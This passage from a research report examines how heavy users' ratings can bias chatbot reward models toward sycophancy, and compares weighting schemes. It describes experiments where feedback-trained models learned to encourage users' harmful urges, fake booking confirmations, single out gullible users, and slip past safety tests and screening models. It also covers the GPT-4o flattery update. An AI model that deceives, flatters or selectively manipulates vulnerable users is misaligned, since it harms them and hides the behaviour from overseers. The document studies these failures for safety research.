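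| Correlation between use and dependence | Share of messages with a sixfold gap | Share with a 17-fold gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% |
| 0.2 | 14% | 17% |
| 0.44 | 21% | 30% |
| 1 (the heaviest users are the most dependent) | 42% | 67% |

The bottom row shows what would happen if the premise were literally true. With Suh and colleagues' correlation of 0.44, the most dependent tenth of users would have two to three times their proportional weight, which is much less than in that row but still substantial. About 70% of the heaviest tenth of users would fall outside the most dependent tenth.

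The estimate is crude because the gaps come from workplaces, the correlation comes from only 114 people, and it assumes that dependence scores follow a bell curve, when most people score near the bottom. Only 7 of Suh and colleagues' participants scored above the midpoint for problematic use, so even the "most dependent tenth" of that sample included people with no serious problem. The correlation could also be stronger on a companion app than in a code editor, since fewer of the companion app's heavy users are there to work.

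### Wanting, liking and benefiting

Even a perfect measure of dependence wouldn't show whether dependent users enjoy or benefit from what they use. The psychologists Kent Berridge and Terry Robinson distinguish wanting something, the pull to seek it out, from liking it, the pleasure it gives. The two usually go together, but they can separate, most severely in addiction, where people pursue a drug they no longer much enjoy. People can also want and like things that do them no good.

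Usage logs mostly record wanting rather than liking. *Approximating the Manifold Structure of Attributed Incentive Salience* (2021) estimates wanting from large behavioral datasets and largely sets liking aside because it is hard to measure outside a laboratory. A chatbot company can at least ask users for ratings, but someone's rating of one reply doesn't show how they feel about their habit of using the chatbot.

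Kirk and colleagues tested whether wanting a chatbot can diverge from liking it. They used a steering vector, an adjustment to a model's internal activity, to make versions of an open model whose manner ranged from cold and formal to warm and eager for a relationship. The 2,028 participants each talked to one version for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. After each conversation they rated how engaging and likeable it was on a 100-point scale, and each week they said how sad they felt when conversations ended.

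In the first session, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones. By the twentieth session the gap had shrunk to 4 points, because people tired of the warm versions and grew to like the cold ones more. Sadness at the end of conversations rose, and rose faster with the warm versions. People who talked to those versions also became about 6 points more interested in seeking AI companionship in future. After four weeks, the warm versions had produced no measurable benefit to emotional or social health.

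The rise in sadness came mostly in the last week, when participants were about to lose access, and being a little sad at the end of a month-long routine isn't the same as craving. Kirk and colleagues also report that 23% of participants came to want the AI more while liking it less. That figure means little by itself, because they sorted participants into four groups by whether wanting and liking each went up or down, and about a quarter would land in each group if both trends were random noise.

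The comparison between randomized groups is better evidence. For every 23 people who talked to a relationship-seeking version instead of a colder one, one additional person showed this pattern. When they also discussed emotional topics, there was one additional person for every 11, compared with people who discussed politics with a colder version.

People's behavior can also be a poor guide to whether they benefit. Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025), in *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, had 2,302 British adults talk to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed a personal problem, and a control group discussed hobbies. Two to three weeks later, about 76% of the first group said they had followed the chatbot's advice, compared with 60% of the control group. But the first group's well-being was no better than the control group's. The study tested a single conversation, so it can't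 show what happens to people who ask for advice every day.

### Retention and preference

A developer who treats a returning user as a satisfied one assumes that people want to use a product more when they like it more and benefit more from it. That may be roughly true of a code editor, because the user can see whether the code works and can switch to a competitor, though an employer may have chosen the tool. Kirk and colleagues' results give reason to doubt it for a chatbot that people use for company. Early ratings overstated how much people would like a warm chatbot a month later, and measuring retention wouldn't necessarily correct the error, because the desire to come back can grow while enjoyment fades.

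In Zhang and colleagues' survey, people who used Character.AI more intensively at the start were also more likely to be using chatbots a year later (an odds ratio of 1.95), while using it mainly for companionship made no clear difference (1.03). With repeated retraining, more of the data would therefore come from intensive users, whatever their reasons for using chatbots.

When heavy users favor a chatbot's style, some of the preference that a developer measures may come from having used the chatbot. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reanalyzed the 981-person trial and found that daily conversations shifted people toward discussing personal matters with AI and away from discussing them with humans, but only when the conversations were personal. In separate experiments, the researchers asked people whether they wanted to share an emotional experience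 with a human or an AI, then assigned them a partner at random. Only people who had chosen the AI rated its support above a human's. But five minutes with the AI made people more willing to choose it next time, including those who had asked for a human.

The effects of a forced break hint at the same thing. Two weeks after Zhao and colleagues' participants were free to use AI again, those who had abstained for longer reported spending less time on it than the others. If their earlier use had only reflected their preferences, the break should have made no difference. But among the 326 people who shared their ChatGPT records, the difference in actual use wasn't significant, so the break may have changed how participants saw their habits more than the habits themselves.

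### The missing measurement

None of these studies reports which replies dependent people rate highly. To find out, a company would need to know how many ratings each user gives, which replies that user favors, and how the same user scores on a dependence questionnaire. OpenAI has done most of the groundwork. For about 400 voice users, Phang and colleagues linked survey answers to the classifications of their conversations, but they reported nothing about those users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

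The answer could make the problem considerably larger or smaller. An earlier example assumed a correlation of 0.2 between how much people rate and how much they prefer validating replies, and per-message weighting then shifted the average preference by 8 to 21 percentage points. If heavy raters prefer validation only because more of them are dependent, that correlation equals the correlation between rating volume and dependence multiplied by the correlation between dependence and preferring validation. If the first is 0.44 and the second is 0.3, the product is 0.13 and the shift is 5 to 14 points. The 0.44 comes from how often people use AI, not how often they rate it, and the 0.3 is a guess.

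## What models learned when rewarded for users' approval

Researchers can study what models learn when developers reward them for users' approval, even without knowing which replies dependent users favor. The evidence comes from a simulation in which some users rewarded harmful replies, a ChatGPT update that OpenAI withdrew within days, and half a million Claude conversations that users had rated.

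### Training on simulated thumbs

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained small language models to please simulated users in four settings:

| Setting | What the simulated users rewarded | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | Support for a harmful urge, such as taking drugs or stealing | To encourage the urge |
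| Booking travel, tables or events | News that the booking had gone through, although the booking tool always failed | To hide the failure or invent a confirmation |
| Advice on a risky choice | Conversations in which they took the risk and enjoyed it | To play down the danger |
| Politics | Agreement with the views their questions implied | To agree, however extreme the view |

The main experiments started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open model that already had safety training. Another language model played the user and rated each reply from 1 to 10. Because it was bad at giving thumbs-up or thumbs-down only occasionally, the team counted the highest-rated sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up and the lowest-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down. They trained the chatbot on these conversations with KTO, the algorithm for single good-or-bad labels, then collected new conversations with the updated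 chatbot and repeated the process until ratings stopped rising.

Harmful behavior appeared within a few rounds and kept getting worse. When a chef with a history of heroin use asked about taking a small dose before a critic's visit, the chatbot called it a great idea. It told a transplant patient that skipping one dose of anti-rejection medicine probably wouldn't make much difference. In the booking setting, the average rating rose from 2.9 to 8.3 because users couldn't see that the tool had failed. Similar behavior appeared in Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters.

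Some of what the chatbots learned carried over to settings they had never trained on. The chatbot trained on risky choices also told users that failed bookings had succeeded. The one trained on therapy talk received an average score of 9.6 from users asking about politics, as high as the chatbot trained on politics and well above the original model's 6.8.

These results show that a model's safety training can fail quickly when users reward harmful behavior. They don't show how often real users reward it, because the researchers designed the simulated users to do so. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that it is unrealistic for a booking tool to always fail, or for a risky choice to always leave people happy. The simulated conversations also lasted only one or two turns, so the experiment doesn't represent people who have talked to the same chatbot every night for months.

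They point out that the best-known cases of chatbots encouraging vulnerable people to do serious harm happened on platforms known to optimize for user feedback, including Chai. This fits their results, but companion apps may also attract more people in distress, whatever behavior the developers reward.

### Singling out vulnerable users

Most people who tell a chatbot about an addiction probably wouldn't reward it for encouraging a relapse. The team therefore repeated the therapy-talk experiment with two kinds of user. "Gameable" users gave high ratings to replies that supported the harmful urge, and the others preferred honest advice. The chatbot started each conversation with a short "memory" of the user, which described gameable users as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot and the others as independent.

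Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to encourage harm in conversations with them while giving everyone else sensible advice. In one comparison, two versions of a restaurant owner, one independent and one gullible, sent the same message about losing his temper with his staff and his wife. The chatbot praised the independent version for facing the problem and offered to look for its causes. It told the gullible version to yell more often and said his wife should be more submissive.

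The average ratings explain why training produced this split:

| Chatbot | Rating from gameable users | Rating from other users |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 4.3 | 6.8 |
| Trained only on gameable users | 8.6 | 1.4 |
| Trained on a population with 2% gameable users | 6.5 | 7.1 |

In a population with 2% gameable users, a chatbot that encouraged everyone's worst urges would get an average rating of about 1.6, compared with 6.7 before training. A chatbot that does so only with gameable users avoids that drop, so a small group's share of the data matters little once a model can recognize its members. Both groups rated the selectively harmful chatbot higher than the original, so a developer who tested it on user satisfaction would have seen an improvement in both.

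Real chatbots are unlikely to be told outright that a user is gullible, so the team tested other clues. When they replaced the character traits with a favorite color, red for gameable users and blue for the rest, the chatbot learned to exploit the difference even faster. They then removed the memory, leaving only subtle differences in users' first messages. The chatbot had trouble telling users apart from one message but did better after a second. It could also learn from the second message alone, when the two groups' first messages were identical. In these two-message versions, it behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of conversations with others.

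In all of these follow-ups, however, half of the users were gameable. If only 2% were, and the chatbot misidentified users at the same rates, gameable users would make up 7% of the people it treated as gameable, so encouraging harm would usually earn a bad rating. The result for very small groups may therefore depend on a clear clue that a user is gameable, such as a stored memory or a long history of conversations, which a chatbot is most likely to have for its regular users.

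Paid raters are harder to exploit in this way. A chatbot usually has no information about the rater who will judge its reply, so training can teach it to exploit only weaknesses that raters share. But a user's prompt may reveal what that person wants to hear.

### Safeguards that failed or backfired

Williams and colleagues first tried mixing standard safety examples into the training. This did little to reduce harmful behavior, even when safety examples made up 75% of the data, but it did improve the chatbot's results on public tests. On a test of toxic language, 12% of prompts produced at least one toxic completion in 25 attempts from the original model, compared with 4% from the therapy-talk chatbot with added safety training. That chatbot also scored better than the original on two sycophancy tests, although it still encouraged users' harmful urges.

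The targeted behavior also didn't show up in public tests. The chatbot trained with 2% gameable users scored almost the same as the original model on all three tests, which would be expected if the test prompts didn't resemble messages from gameable users. An outside evaluator who doesn't know what distinguishes those users would have trouble finding the problem.

The team then used another model, GPT-4o-mini, to filter harmful conversations out of the training data. They tried a general instruction, a written set of principles, a five-point harm score, and a version that used the rejected conversations as bad examples. Filtering often reduced harmful behavior, but no version was clearly best.

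In the booking setting, screening made the behavior subtler. The chatbot stopped inventing confirmations and began to talk people out of booking. It agreed with one user that subtitles could be tiring and suggested trying a shorter film before committing to a weekend pass for a film festival. The screening model was shown the booking errors and told that hiding them from the user was deceptive, but it still let many of these conversations through. Users would also have more trouble noticing the problem, because they would discover a false confirmation on arriving at the restaurant, but may never learn that the tool had failed if they decide not to go.

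In conversations about therapy and politics, screening removed most of the clearly harmful examples, but the chatbot still learned harmful behavior from borderline ones. This is probably because users' ratings determined which of the remaining conversations counted as best. If users give the highest ratings to the most validating replies that pass the screen, each round of training starts with a slightly more validating chatbot.

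By current standards, these models were small and the screening model was fairly weak, so a developer today could probably screen better. But the developer would still depend on one model to catch all the bad behavior that the ratings reinforce in another.

### OpenAI's update of April 2025

A similar problem occurred with real users of GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. An update in April 2025 made the chatbot flatter people, validate doubts, fuel anger and urge impulsive actions. According to OpenAI, the update combined a new reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings with changes to memory and fresher data, among other things. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately, but the company believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

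For example, suppose the main reward scores a flattering reply one point lower than an honest one, while the thumbs reward scores it two points higher. If the developer gives the main reward a weight of 0.8 and the thumbs reward 0.2, the honest reply wins by 0.4 points. If the developer changes the weights to 0.6 and 0.4, the flattering reply wins by 0.2 points, even though users' opinions haven't changed.

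Before the launch, OpenAI's offline tests looked good, and people in the A/B test seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers said it felt slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy. It launched the new version because users had responded well, which it later called "the wrong call". The rollout finished on April 25. Late on April 27, OpenAI tried to limit the damage by changing the chatbot's standing instructions, and on April 28 it began returning users to an earlier version.

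OpenAI's account refers only to "usage patterns" in the A/B test. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) gives more detail, based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. By that April, the rate at which people returned each day or week had become an important measure inside the company. OpenAI tested several candidate versions on users. Four employees said that users preferred the replies from one version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone objected that HH was too eager to keep conversations going and to validate people, but OpenAI put the metrics first. The company later investigated and found that it had given too much weight in training to exchanges that users liked.

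OpenAI has not reported who gave the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, how many ratings it used, or how many came from each person. It also has not disclosed how long the A/B test ran or whether the test counted people or messages. The episode is good evidence that rewarding approval can make a chatbot sycophantic, but it doesn't show that heavy users were responsible.

However, Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that ChatGPT's most vocal users hated the update as soon as it came out. Nobody seems to have measured whether they were also heavy users, but if they were, then at least some heavy users disliked the flattery that the average tester had enjoyed.

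In June 2026, a coalition of 42 state attorneys general demanded OpenAI's records on user engagement, retention, sycophancy and other subjects, according to Tech Times' *ChatGPT Faces 42-State Probe* (2026). More information may emerge as a result.

### How much flattery comes from feedback

The thumbs reward can't fully explain ChatGPT's sycophancy. OpenAI describes the reward as new in the April update, but the late-March version that the company went back to was also too flattering, as its chief executive, Sam Altman, soon acknowledged.

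Some sycophancy may start before preference learning. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) measured sycophancy after each stage of training in three open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. They tested whether the models gave up a correct answer under pressure, agreed with a user's opinions, and protected a user's self-image. By the end of supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from example answers, the models already had at least 92% of the sycophancy they would show after preference learning. Preference learning raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points.

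The largest increase after fine-tuning was in how often one model, OLMo 3, agreed with users' opinions. The rate rose from 80% to 82% during preference learning, then to 94% in a final stage that rewarded answers a computer could verify as correct. That final stage did not reward users' approval, so sycophancy can evidently grow without such a reward.

This result is a useful correction to the common claim that human preferences are the main source of sycophancy. But it is limited evidence about thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from live users, because Yang and colleagues studied models trained on published preference datasets, none of which learned from repeated rounds of its own users' ratings. The result is also compatible with what happened to GPT-4o. Under the rule Shapira and colleagues derived, a reward has more effect on a behavior the model already shows fairly often than on a rare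 one, so early training could make a model somewhat sycophantic and users' approval could then make it more so.

Users' preference for agreement also isn't always a preference for flattery. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examines three preference datasets, including votes from Chatbot Arena. Preferred replies were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common, and the largest differences often occurred where agreeing with the user was appropriate. If heavy users favor validating replies, a developer would need to check whether the validation was appropriate before treating this preference as a bias.

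*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that a model needed at least 75,000 comparisons from one large dataset to become as sycophantic as a model trained on all of it, so over 70% of the data could have been discarded without reducing sycophancy. The researchers conclude that the signal is spread thinly through the data and hard to filter out. If the same is true of users' ratings, removing a few prolific raters wouldn't solve the problem. However, the experiment chose which comparisons to keep at random, which leaves the mix of data roughly unchanged. Removing one group of people could have a different effect if that group had unusual preferences.

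### What Claude's users approved of

*Who's in Charge?*, Anthropic's study of Claude, is the best evidence here on how real users rate potentially harmful conversations. Researchers used language models to classify 1.5 million consumer conversations from one week in December 2025 for three risks: that the user would come away with false beliefs, adopt Claude's moral judgments in place of their own, or let Claude make personal decisions that didn't reflect their values. Examples include Claude confirming that a person is the target of a conspiracy, declaring someone's partner a narcissist, and writing a breakup message for the user to send word for word.

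The study calls this "disempowerment potential" because a transcript rarely shows what the user went on to believe or do. Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe risk of false beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. In about one conversation in 300, users showed signs of severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis. The risks were more common in conversations with vulnerable or dependent users.

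The risks also depended heavily on the subject. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle carried a moderate or severe risk, compared with under 1% of those about software development, which made up around 40% of use. So a programmer who uses Claude all day would contribute many conversations but few risky ones. But the study's summaries of severe cases mostly describe very long conversations, some with over 200 exchanges. That suggests intense use, although a longer conversation also gives a classifier more chances to flag a risk.

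The researchers examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk of any of the three kinds got a higher proportion of thumbs-up than the average conversation. This pattern was consistent across subjects, so it doesn't seem to arise just because people give more generous ratings when they discuss personal matters.

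However, approval was well below average when a conversation showed that the user had already gone against their own values by acting on Claude's words or judgments. Some people had sent messages that Claude wrote and immediately regretted it. But approval stayed above average when users had adopted false beliefs and in some cases acted on them, presumably because they still thought the beliefs were true.

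Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings therefore seem to capture harm that people notice during the conversation. The exception partly results from the method, because the researchers used regret as one of the signs to identify these cases. Someone who regrets a message a week later and never tells Claude would still count as satisfied.

Users rated whole conversations, so a high rating for a risky one doesn't prove that they liked the risky part. Nobody knows how the same person would have rated a more careful reply, and someone who describes a personal problem may simply be grateful for an answer. The data do show that a developer relying on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to detect harm would have missed these conversations.

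The share of rated conversations with a moderate or severe risk also rose over the year, especially from about June 2025, though it stayed below 10%. Anthropic's release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 shortly before then can't fully explain the rise, because the increase was spread over several months. A shift toward riskier subjects can't fully explain it either, because the rates also rose within those subjects.

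The people giving ratings may have changed instead. As models improve, fewer users have a failed task to complain about, so personal conversations can make up a larger share of the ratings. Suppose 50 of 1,000 rated conversations are risky. If 300 ratings about ordinary failures disappear, the risky share rises from 5% to about 7%, even though the number of risky conversations hasn't changed. Users may also have become more willing to confide in Claude.

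The researchers analyzed each conversation separately and didn't track users across conversations, so the rise in approval could reflect the opinions of many people or of a smaller number who rate often. If it reflects the smaller group, the averages are less certain than the published margins of error suggest.

Higher approval affects training only if the reward model reflects it. To test a reward model, the researchers generated 3,600 conversations and selected the 360 most likely to draw out disempowering replies. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 32 replies to each, and a standard Anthropic preference model, trained to favor helpful, honest and harmless replies, picked the best from samples of different sizes. The share of disempowering replies among its picks changed little as the samples grew, so the preference model neither encouraged nor discouraged them.

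This result is more reassuring than the raw thumbs ratings, and it suggests that a broader reward can avoid passing on users' approval of risky replies. But the model that graded the replies was inconsistent, which could have hidden a small effect, and the prompts were artificial. The researchers also don't say that this preference model had learned from Claude users' thumbs ratings, so the test can't show what a reward model trained mainly on those ratings would do.

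### Isolating the effect of heavy users

Williams and colleagues showed that training on approval can cause harm, but they used simulated users. OpenAI saw a model's behavior change with real users, but it had altered several things at once and hasn't published a comparison with and without the reward based on thumbs ratings. Anthropic's researchers had real ratings but didn't train a model on them. Training on approval can therefore probably reward harmful behavior that users fail to notice, but it is much less clear how large the effect is in current products.

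None of the three studies varied the weight of heavy users' feedback. In the simulation, each user appeared in only one conversation, so there were no heavy users, and 2% of users supplied 2% of the data. No study published in 2026 appears to have varied that weight either.

A company that can link ratings to users could run the experiment without collecting new data. It would train two reward models on the same ratings, one weighted per message and the other per user. It would then use each to train a chatbot and compare how often the chatbots flattered people or encouraged harm. Unequal weights also make training noisier, so the company would need a third version that assigned the same set of weights to users at random. If the per-message chatbot were more sycophantic than both others, heavy users' preferences would be the likely cause.

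Researchers outside the companies could adapt the simulation, whose code is public, to let gameable users rate more often. The published ratings suggest that if the chatbot couldn't tell users apart, encouraging everybody's harmful urges would earn a higher average rating than the original model's behavior only if gameable users supplied over 55% of the ratings. If they made up 2% of the population, each would have to rate about 61 times as often as other users, and if they made up 10%, about 11 times as often. These estimates are rough because they compare average ratings, whereas the actual training used only the best and worst conversations. They also apply to behavior that other users hated. Mild flattery, which most people tolerate or even enjoy, could come out ahead with gameable users supplying a much smaller share of the ratings.

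## Reweighting the data so that each user counts

A developer who suspects that heavy users distort a reward model can change how much those users' ratings count without collecting new data. Builders of recommender systems have done something similar for at least a decade. *Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations* (Covington and Adams, 2016) describes the two neural networks that chose videos for YouTube's users. The first, which narrowed millions of videos to a few hundred, was trained on a fixed number of examples per user, however much each person watched. According to *Deep Neural Networks for Youtube Recommendations (Paper Summary)* (2017), this kept a small group of very active users from dominating the loss and improved performance in live tests. The second network, which ranked the remaining videos, weighted each clicked video by how long the user had watched it.

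### Caps and equal weights

Equal weighting is one end of a family of schemes. If user u has left n_u ratings, the developer can set that user's total weight to

n_u^α

by multiplying each of the user's ratings by n_u^(α − 1). Setting α to 1 gives per-message weighting, and setting it to 0 gives per-user weighting. Values in between still give heavy users more weight, but less than in proportion to their volume. A cap is a cruder compromise, in which the developer keeps at most, say, 10 randomly chosen ratings from each person.

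In the earlier example, 50 heavy users left 100 ratings each and chose the validating reply 80% of the time, while 950 light users left two each and chose it 40% of the time. The schemes give these results:

| Scheme | Heavy users' share of the weight | Share for the validating reply | Effective number of users | Effective number of ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per message (α = 1) | 72% | 69% | 95 | 6,900 |
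| α = 0.5 | 27% | 51% | 493 | 3,400 |
| Cap of 10 ratings | 21% | 48% | 655 | 2,400 |
| Per user (α = 0) | 5% | 42% | 1,000 | 2,100 |

The validating reply wins if α is above about 0.47 or the cap is 13 or higher. The developer can't determine from the ratings alone which setting is right.

The last two columns show how weighting affects noise under opposite assumptions. If each person always makes the same choice, a second rating from the same person adds nothing, and equal weights give the most precise average. If one person's choices vary as much as those of different people, every rating adds new information, and equal weights waste about 70% of it. Equal weights also amplify accidental clicks by light users, each of which counts 50 times as much as a heavy user's.

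Real ratings fall somewhere in between, and statisticians have a formula for the weights that minimize noise. If r is the correlation between two ratings by the same person, each person's total weight should be proportional to

n_u / (1 + (n_u − 1)r)

With r = 0.1, a heavy user in the example gets a weight of 9.2 and a light user 1.8, so one heavy user counts as much as five light ones instead of fifty. A user's weight never exceeds 1/r, or 10, however many ratings they leave, so the formula works like a soft cap. But it assumes that how much people rate is unrelated to what they prefer. The two are related in the example, and the formula gives the validating reply 48%, six points above the per-user average.

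Weighting users equally adds noise, but usually not enough to be a problem for a large company. Even if every choice in the example is independent, equal weights raise the standard error only from 0.5 to 1.1 percentage points, compared with the 27-point gap between per-message and per-user weighting. For a rare language with a hundredth as many raters, the error would be about 11 points, and a milder correction might be wiser. Capping the number of ratings per user can also remove expertise. Someone who has rated 100 answers about an obscure programming language may be one of the few people able to judge them, so a developer might cap ratings per subject instead of overall.

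The period a cap covers also matters. If a company that retrains every few hours, as Cursor does, capped each user's ratings per training round, a heavy user could reach the cap several times a day.

### Limits that come from privacy

Privacy researchers limit each person's contribution for a different reason. User-level differential privacy guarantees that a trained model would come out almost the same if all of any one person's data had been different. Developers achieve this by adding enough random noise to hide the most prolific contributor. A few prolific people can therefore force a lot of noise on the whole dataset, as *Algorithms for bounding contribution for histogram estimation under user-level privacy* (2022) points out. In the example, a cap of 10 ratings would cut the necessary noise to a tenth but would discard 4,500 of the 6,900 ratings. *How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025), a guide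 to generating private synthetic data, recommends limiting contributions this way when people supply several images each.

*Towards User-level Private Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to reward models. It starts with a simple method that hides a person's choices by flipping some of them at random. At a common privacy setting (ε = 1), the choice of someone who made only one can be recorded correctly 73% of the time. To protect someone who made 100 choices equally well, each can be recorded correctly only 50.25% of the time, which is almost a coin toss.

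At each training step, their own method works out how each of a user's ratings would change the model, averages those changes, and then averages across users with some noise added. This amounts to per-user weighting, and it did better than other privacy-preserving methods at generating text with a chosen sentiment and at summarizing. But the analysis assumes that everyone contributes the same number of ratings, so it doesn't cover cases where some people contribute more than others. The algorithm also discards outliers to keep the noise small, which could remove people with unusual tastes along with bad data.

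Privacy limits restrict the influence of each user but not the combined influence of a group. With a cap of 10, no heavy user in the example can have much effect alone, but the 50 heavy users together still hold 21% of the weight and mostly agree with each other.

### Tests on language models

No one appears to have published a test of equal per-user weights on ratings of chatbot replies. The closest is a live test at OPPO, the phone maker whose assistant suggests queries when people open it. A small language model writes the suggestions, and Shi, Chen and colleagues trained it with KTO on whether users clicked any of them. Because very active users supplied a disproportionate share of the data, they sorted users into groups by activity and multiplied each record by

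w = σ(average click rate − group's click rate) + 0.5

where σ is the logistic function and the rates are in percentage points. A group that clicks one point more often than average gets a weight of 0.77, and a group that clicks one point less often gets 1.23. Click rates generally rose with activity, so the formula mostly reduced the weight of heavy users. It is a mild correction, though. The weights always lie between 0.5 and 1.5, so someone with 50 times as many records as another person would still count for at least 17 times as much.

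Even so, the change helped the people it was meant to help. Among users who had clicked less than average in the past, the click rate rose from 0.78% to 0.85%, an increase of 8%. Among the others it rose by 1%, which could be due to chance. Overall, clicks per suggestion rose by 5%. (Shi, Chen and colleagues report increases of 9.0% for the infrequent clickers and 5.7% overall, apparently because they worked from rounded rates.) The increase among infrequent clickers would remain statistically significant even if repeated visits by the same people made the true standard error three times the simple estimate.

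So reducing heavy users' weight can help light users without visibly hurting heavy ones. But a click on a suggested query is much less informative than a judgment of a reply. It shows that the suggestion was tempting, but not that the user benefited, and a suggestion doesn't offend people the way a flattering or critical answer might.

*High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026) weights reward-model training data by example and source rather than by person. It shows on real human preferences that learned weights can help when the data come from sources of varying quality.

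Personal reward models would make weights less important, because each person's ratings would mainly affect their own chatbot. In *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the preferences everyone in a dataset shares from those of each person. They used two datasets that record who made each comparison, PRISM and Community Alignment. In Community Alignment, modeling personal preferences as well as shared ones changed accuracy on new comparisons by −0.07 percentage points, which is indistinguishable from zero. It didn't help even for people with over 200 comparisons, and for new users with only five, it lowered accuracy by about one point. Modeling personal preferences gave no advantage in PRISM either.

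When the researchers planted artificial preferences in PRISM, accuracy rose from 54% to 83%, so the method could detect strong differences. It could still have missed subtler ones. If people's preferences differ as little as these results suggest, reweighting the data would change a reward model much less than in the example. But the study didn't compare heavy chatbot users with light ones, and a difference too small to predict one person's choices can still shift an average over millions of people.

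### People who seldom or never rate

Per-user weighting still covers only people who rate. A developer can correct for groups of users who seldom rate by weighting each rater by 1/p, where p is the chance that someone like them leaves ratings. This method, adapted from WeChat's correction for live tests, is what survey researchers call propensity weighting.

Suppose the 1,000 raters in the example come from a population of 10,000. Half use the chatbot mainly for work, and 4% of them leave ratings. The other half use it mainly for personal conversation, and 16% of them leave ratings. The raters are therefore 200 work users, of whom 30% prefer the validating reply, and 800 personal users, of whom 45% do. The average over raters is 42%. Propensity weighting counts each work rater 25 times and each personal rater 6.25 times, which gives the two halves equal weight and lowers the average to 37.5%.

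Post-stratification reaches the same figure by another route. The developer averages within each group, then combines the averages according to the groups' known shares of the population. To correct for both volume and silence, the developer can give each rating a weight of

1 / (n_u × p_u)

This again makes the estimate noisier. In this example, the weighted average is only as precise as one from 640 equally weighted people. If some kind of user rates so rarely that p is one in a thousand, each one who does rate counts as a thousand people. Developers can limit such extreme weights, but this brings back some of the bias they were trying to remove.

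More seriously, the method assumes that silent users have the same preferences as raters of the same kind. The 4,800 work users who never rated might be silent because they are satisfied, dislike the chatbot too much to bother, or never noticed the buttons. Giving more weight to the 200 who did rate can't show which. Halpern and colleagues distinguish the problem of combining feedback from the problem of generalizing from the people who gave it to the wider population of users.

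Without assumptions about silent users, the data can only set limits. If 9,000 of 10,000 users are silent and 42% of the 1,000 raters prefer the validating reply, at least 420 people prefer it. If every silent user prefers the critical reply, the true share is 4%, and if every silent user prefers the validating one, it is 94%. In general, if a share s of users is silent and p is now the raters' average preference, the true average lies between

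(1 − s)p and (1 − s)p + s

The economist Charles Manski is known for this kind of worst-case bound. The gap between the two limits equals the share of silent users, so it stays at 90 points whether the company has ten thousand users or ten million. For BlenderBot, where 69% of users never clicked thumbs up or thumbs down, the gap would be 69 points.

Most people would find the extremes implausible, but moderate assumptions may not show which reply is more popular either. If the validating reply's share among silent users is within 20 points of its share among raters, its true share lies between 24% and 60%, so either reply could be more popular. The critical reply is certain to be more popular only if the validating reply's share is less than about 9 points higher among silent users than among raters.

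Asking users directly narrows the range more than any weighting can. If a company asked 1,000 randomly chosen users to compare two replies and 600 answered, the range would shrink from 90 points to 40. The company would have to sample users rather than messages to avoid size bias.

### Weighting people by reliability

A developer might instead give more weight to people who rate carefully. Cai and Li's method, which shows each user replies from a stronger and a weaker model, assumes that a user picks the stronger model's reply with probability

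1/2 + η(μ − 1/2)

Here μ is how often the population as a whole prefers the stronger model, and η is the user's attentiveness, from 0 for random clicking to 1 for full attention. If μ is 70%, a fully attentive user picks the stronger model 70% of the time and a half-attentive one 60%. An algorithm alternates between estimating each user's attentiveness and updating its estimate of how attentiveness varies across users. Cai and Li propose keeping only users whose attentiveness is at least 95% likely to be above a chosen level.

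That rule strongly favors people who have made many choices. Suppose that 80% of people are fully attentive, the rest click at random, and μ is 70%. Someone who has made two choices, both for the stronger model, is 89% likely to be attentive, which is too low to pass. Nobody can pass with fewer than five choices, and a person with exactly five must have chosen the stronger model every time. Someone who picked it in 70 of 100 choices passes easily. If the heavy users in the example were all attentive, the rule would keep them and drop all 950 light users, raising the validating reply's share from 69% to 80%.

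Cai and Li's experiments couldn't reveal this problem, because each of their 400 simulated users made 50 choices. They also used a less strict rule, which kept the 80% of users who seemed most attentive. Training on the filtered data raised the chatbot's win rate against its starting version by one to six percentage points, to 64–73%. A reward model supplied the careful choices, so the experiments show that the method can detect random clicking, but they don't measure how often real users click at random.

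A developer could avoid most of the bias against light users by weighting people according to their expected attentiveness instead of requiring near certainty. In the same example, a light user would get a weight between 0.59 and 0.89, depending on their two choices, and an attentive heavy user would get almost 1.

Telling carelessness from taste is harder. Someone who prefers short answers may read everything closely and still choose the weaker model half the time, and the method would treat their choices as random. Who looks careless also depends on how the developer estimates μ. Suppose the stronger model tends to write validating replies. Estimating μ from the pooled ratings in the example gives 69%, so the light users, who choose validation 40% of the time, look inattentive. Cai and Li suggest having engineers or language experts label a few dozen comparisons instead. That removes heavy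 users' influence on the benchmark, but the method then measures users' attention by their agreement with the experts.

### Protecting the worst-off group

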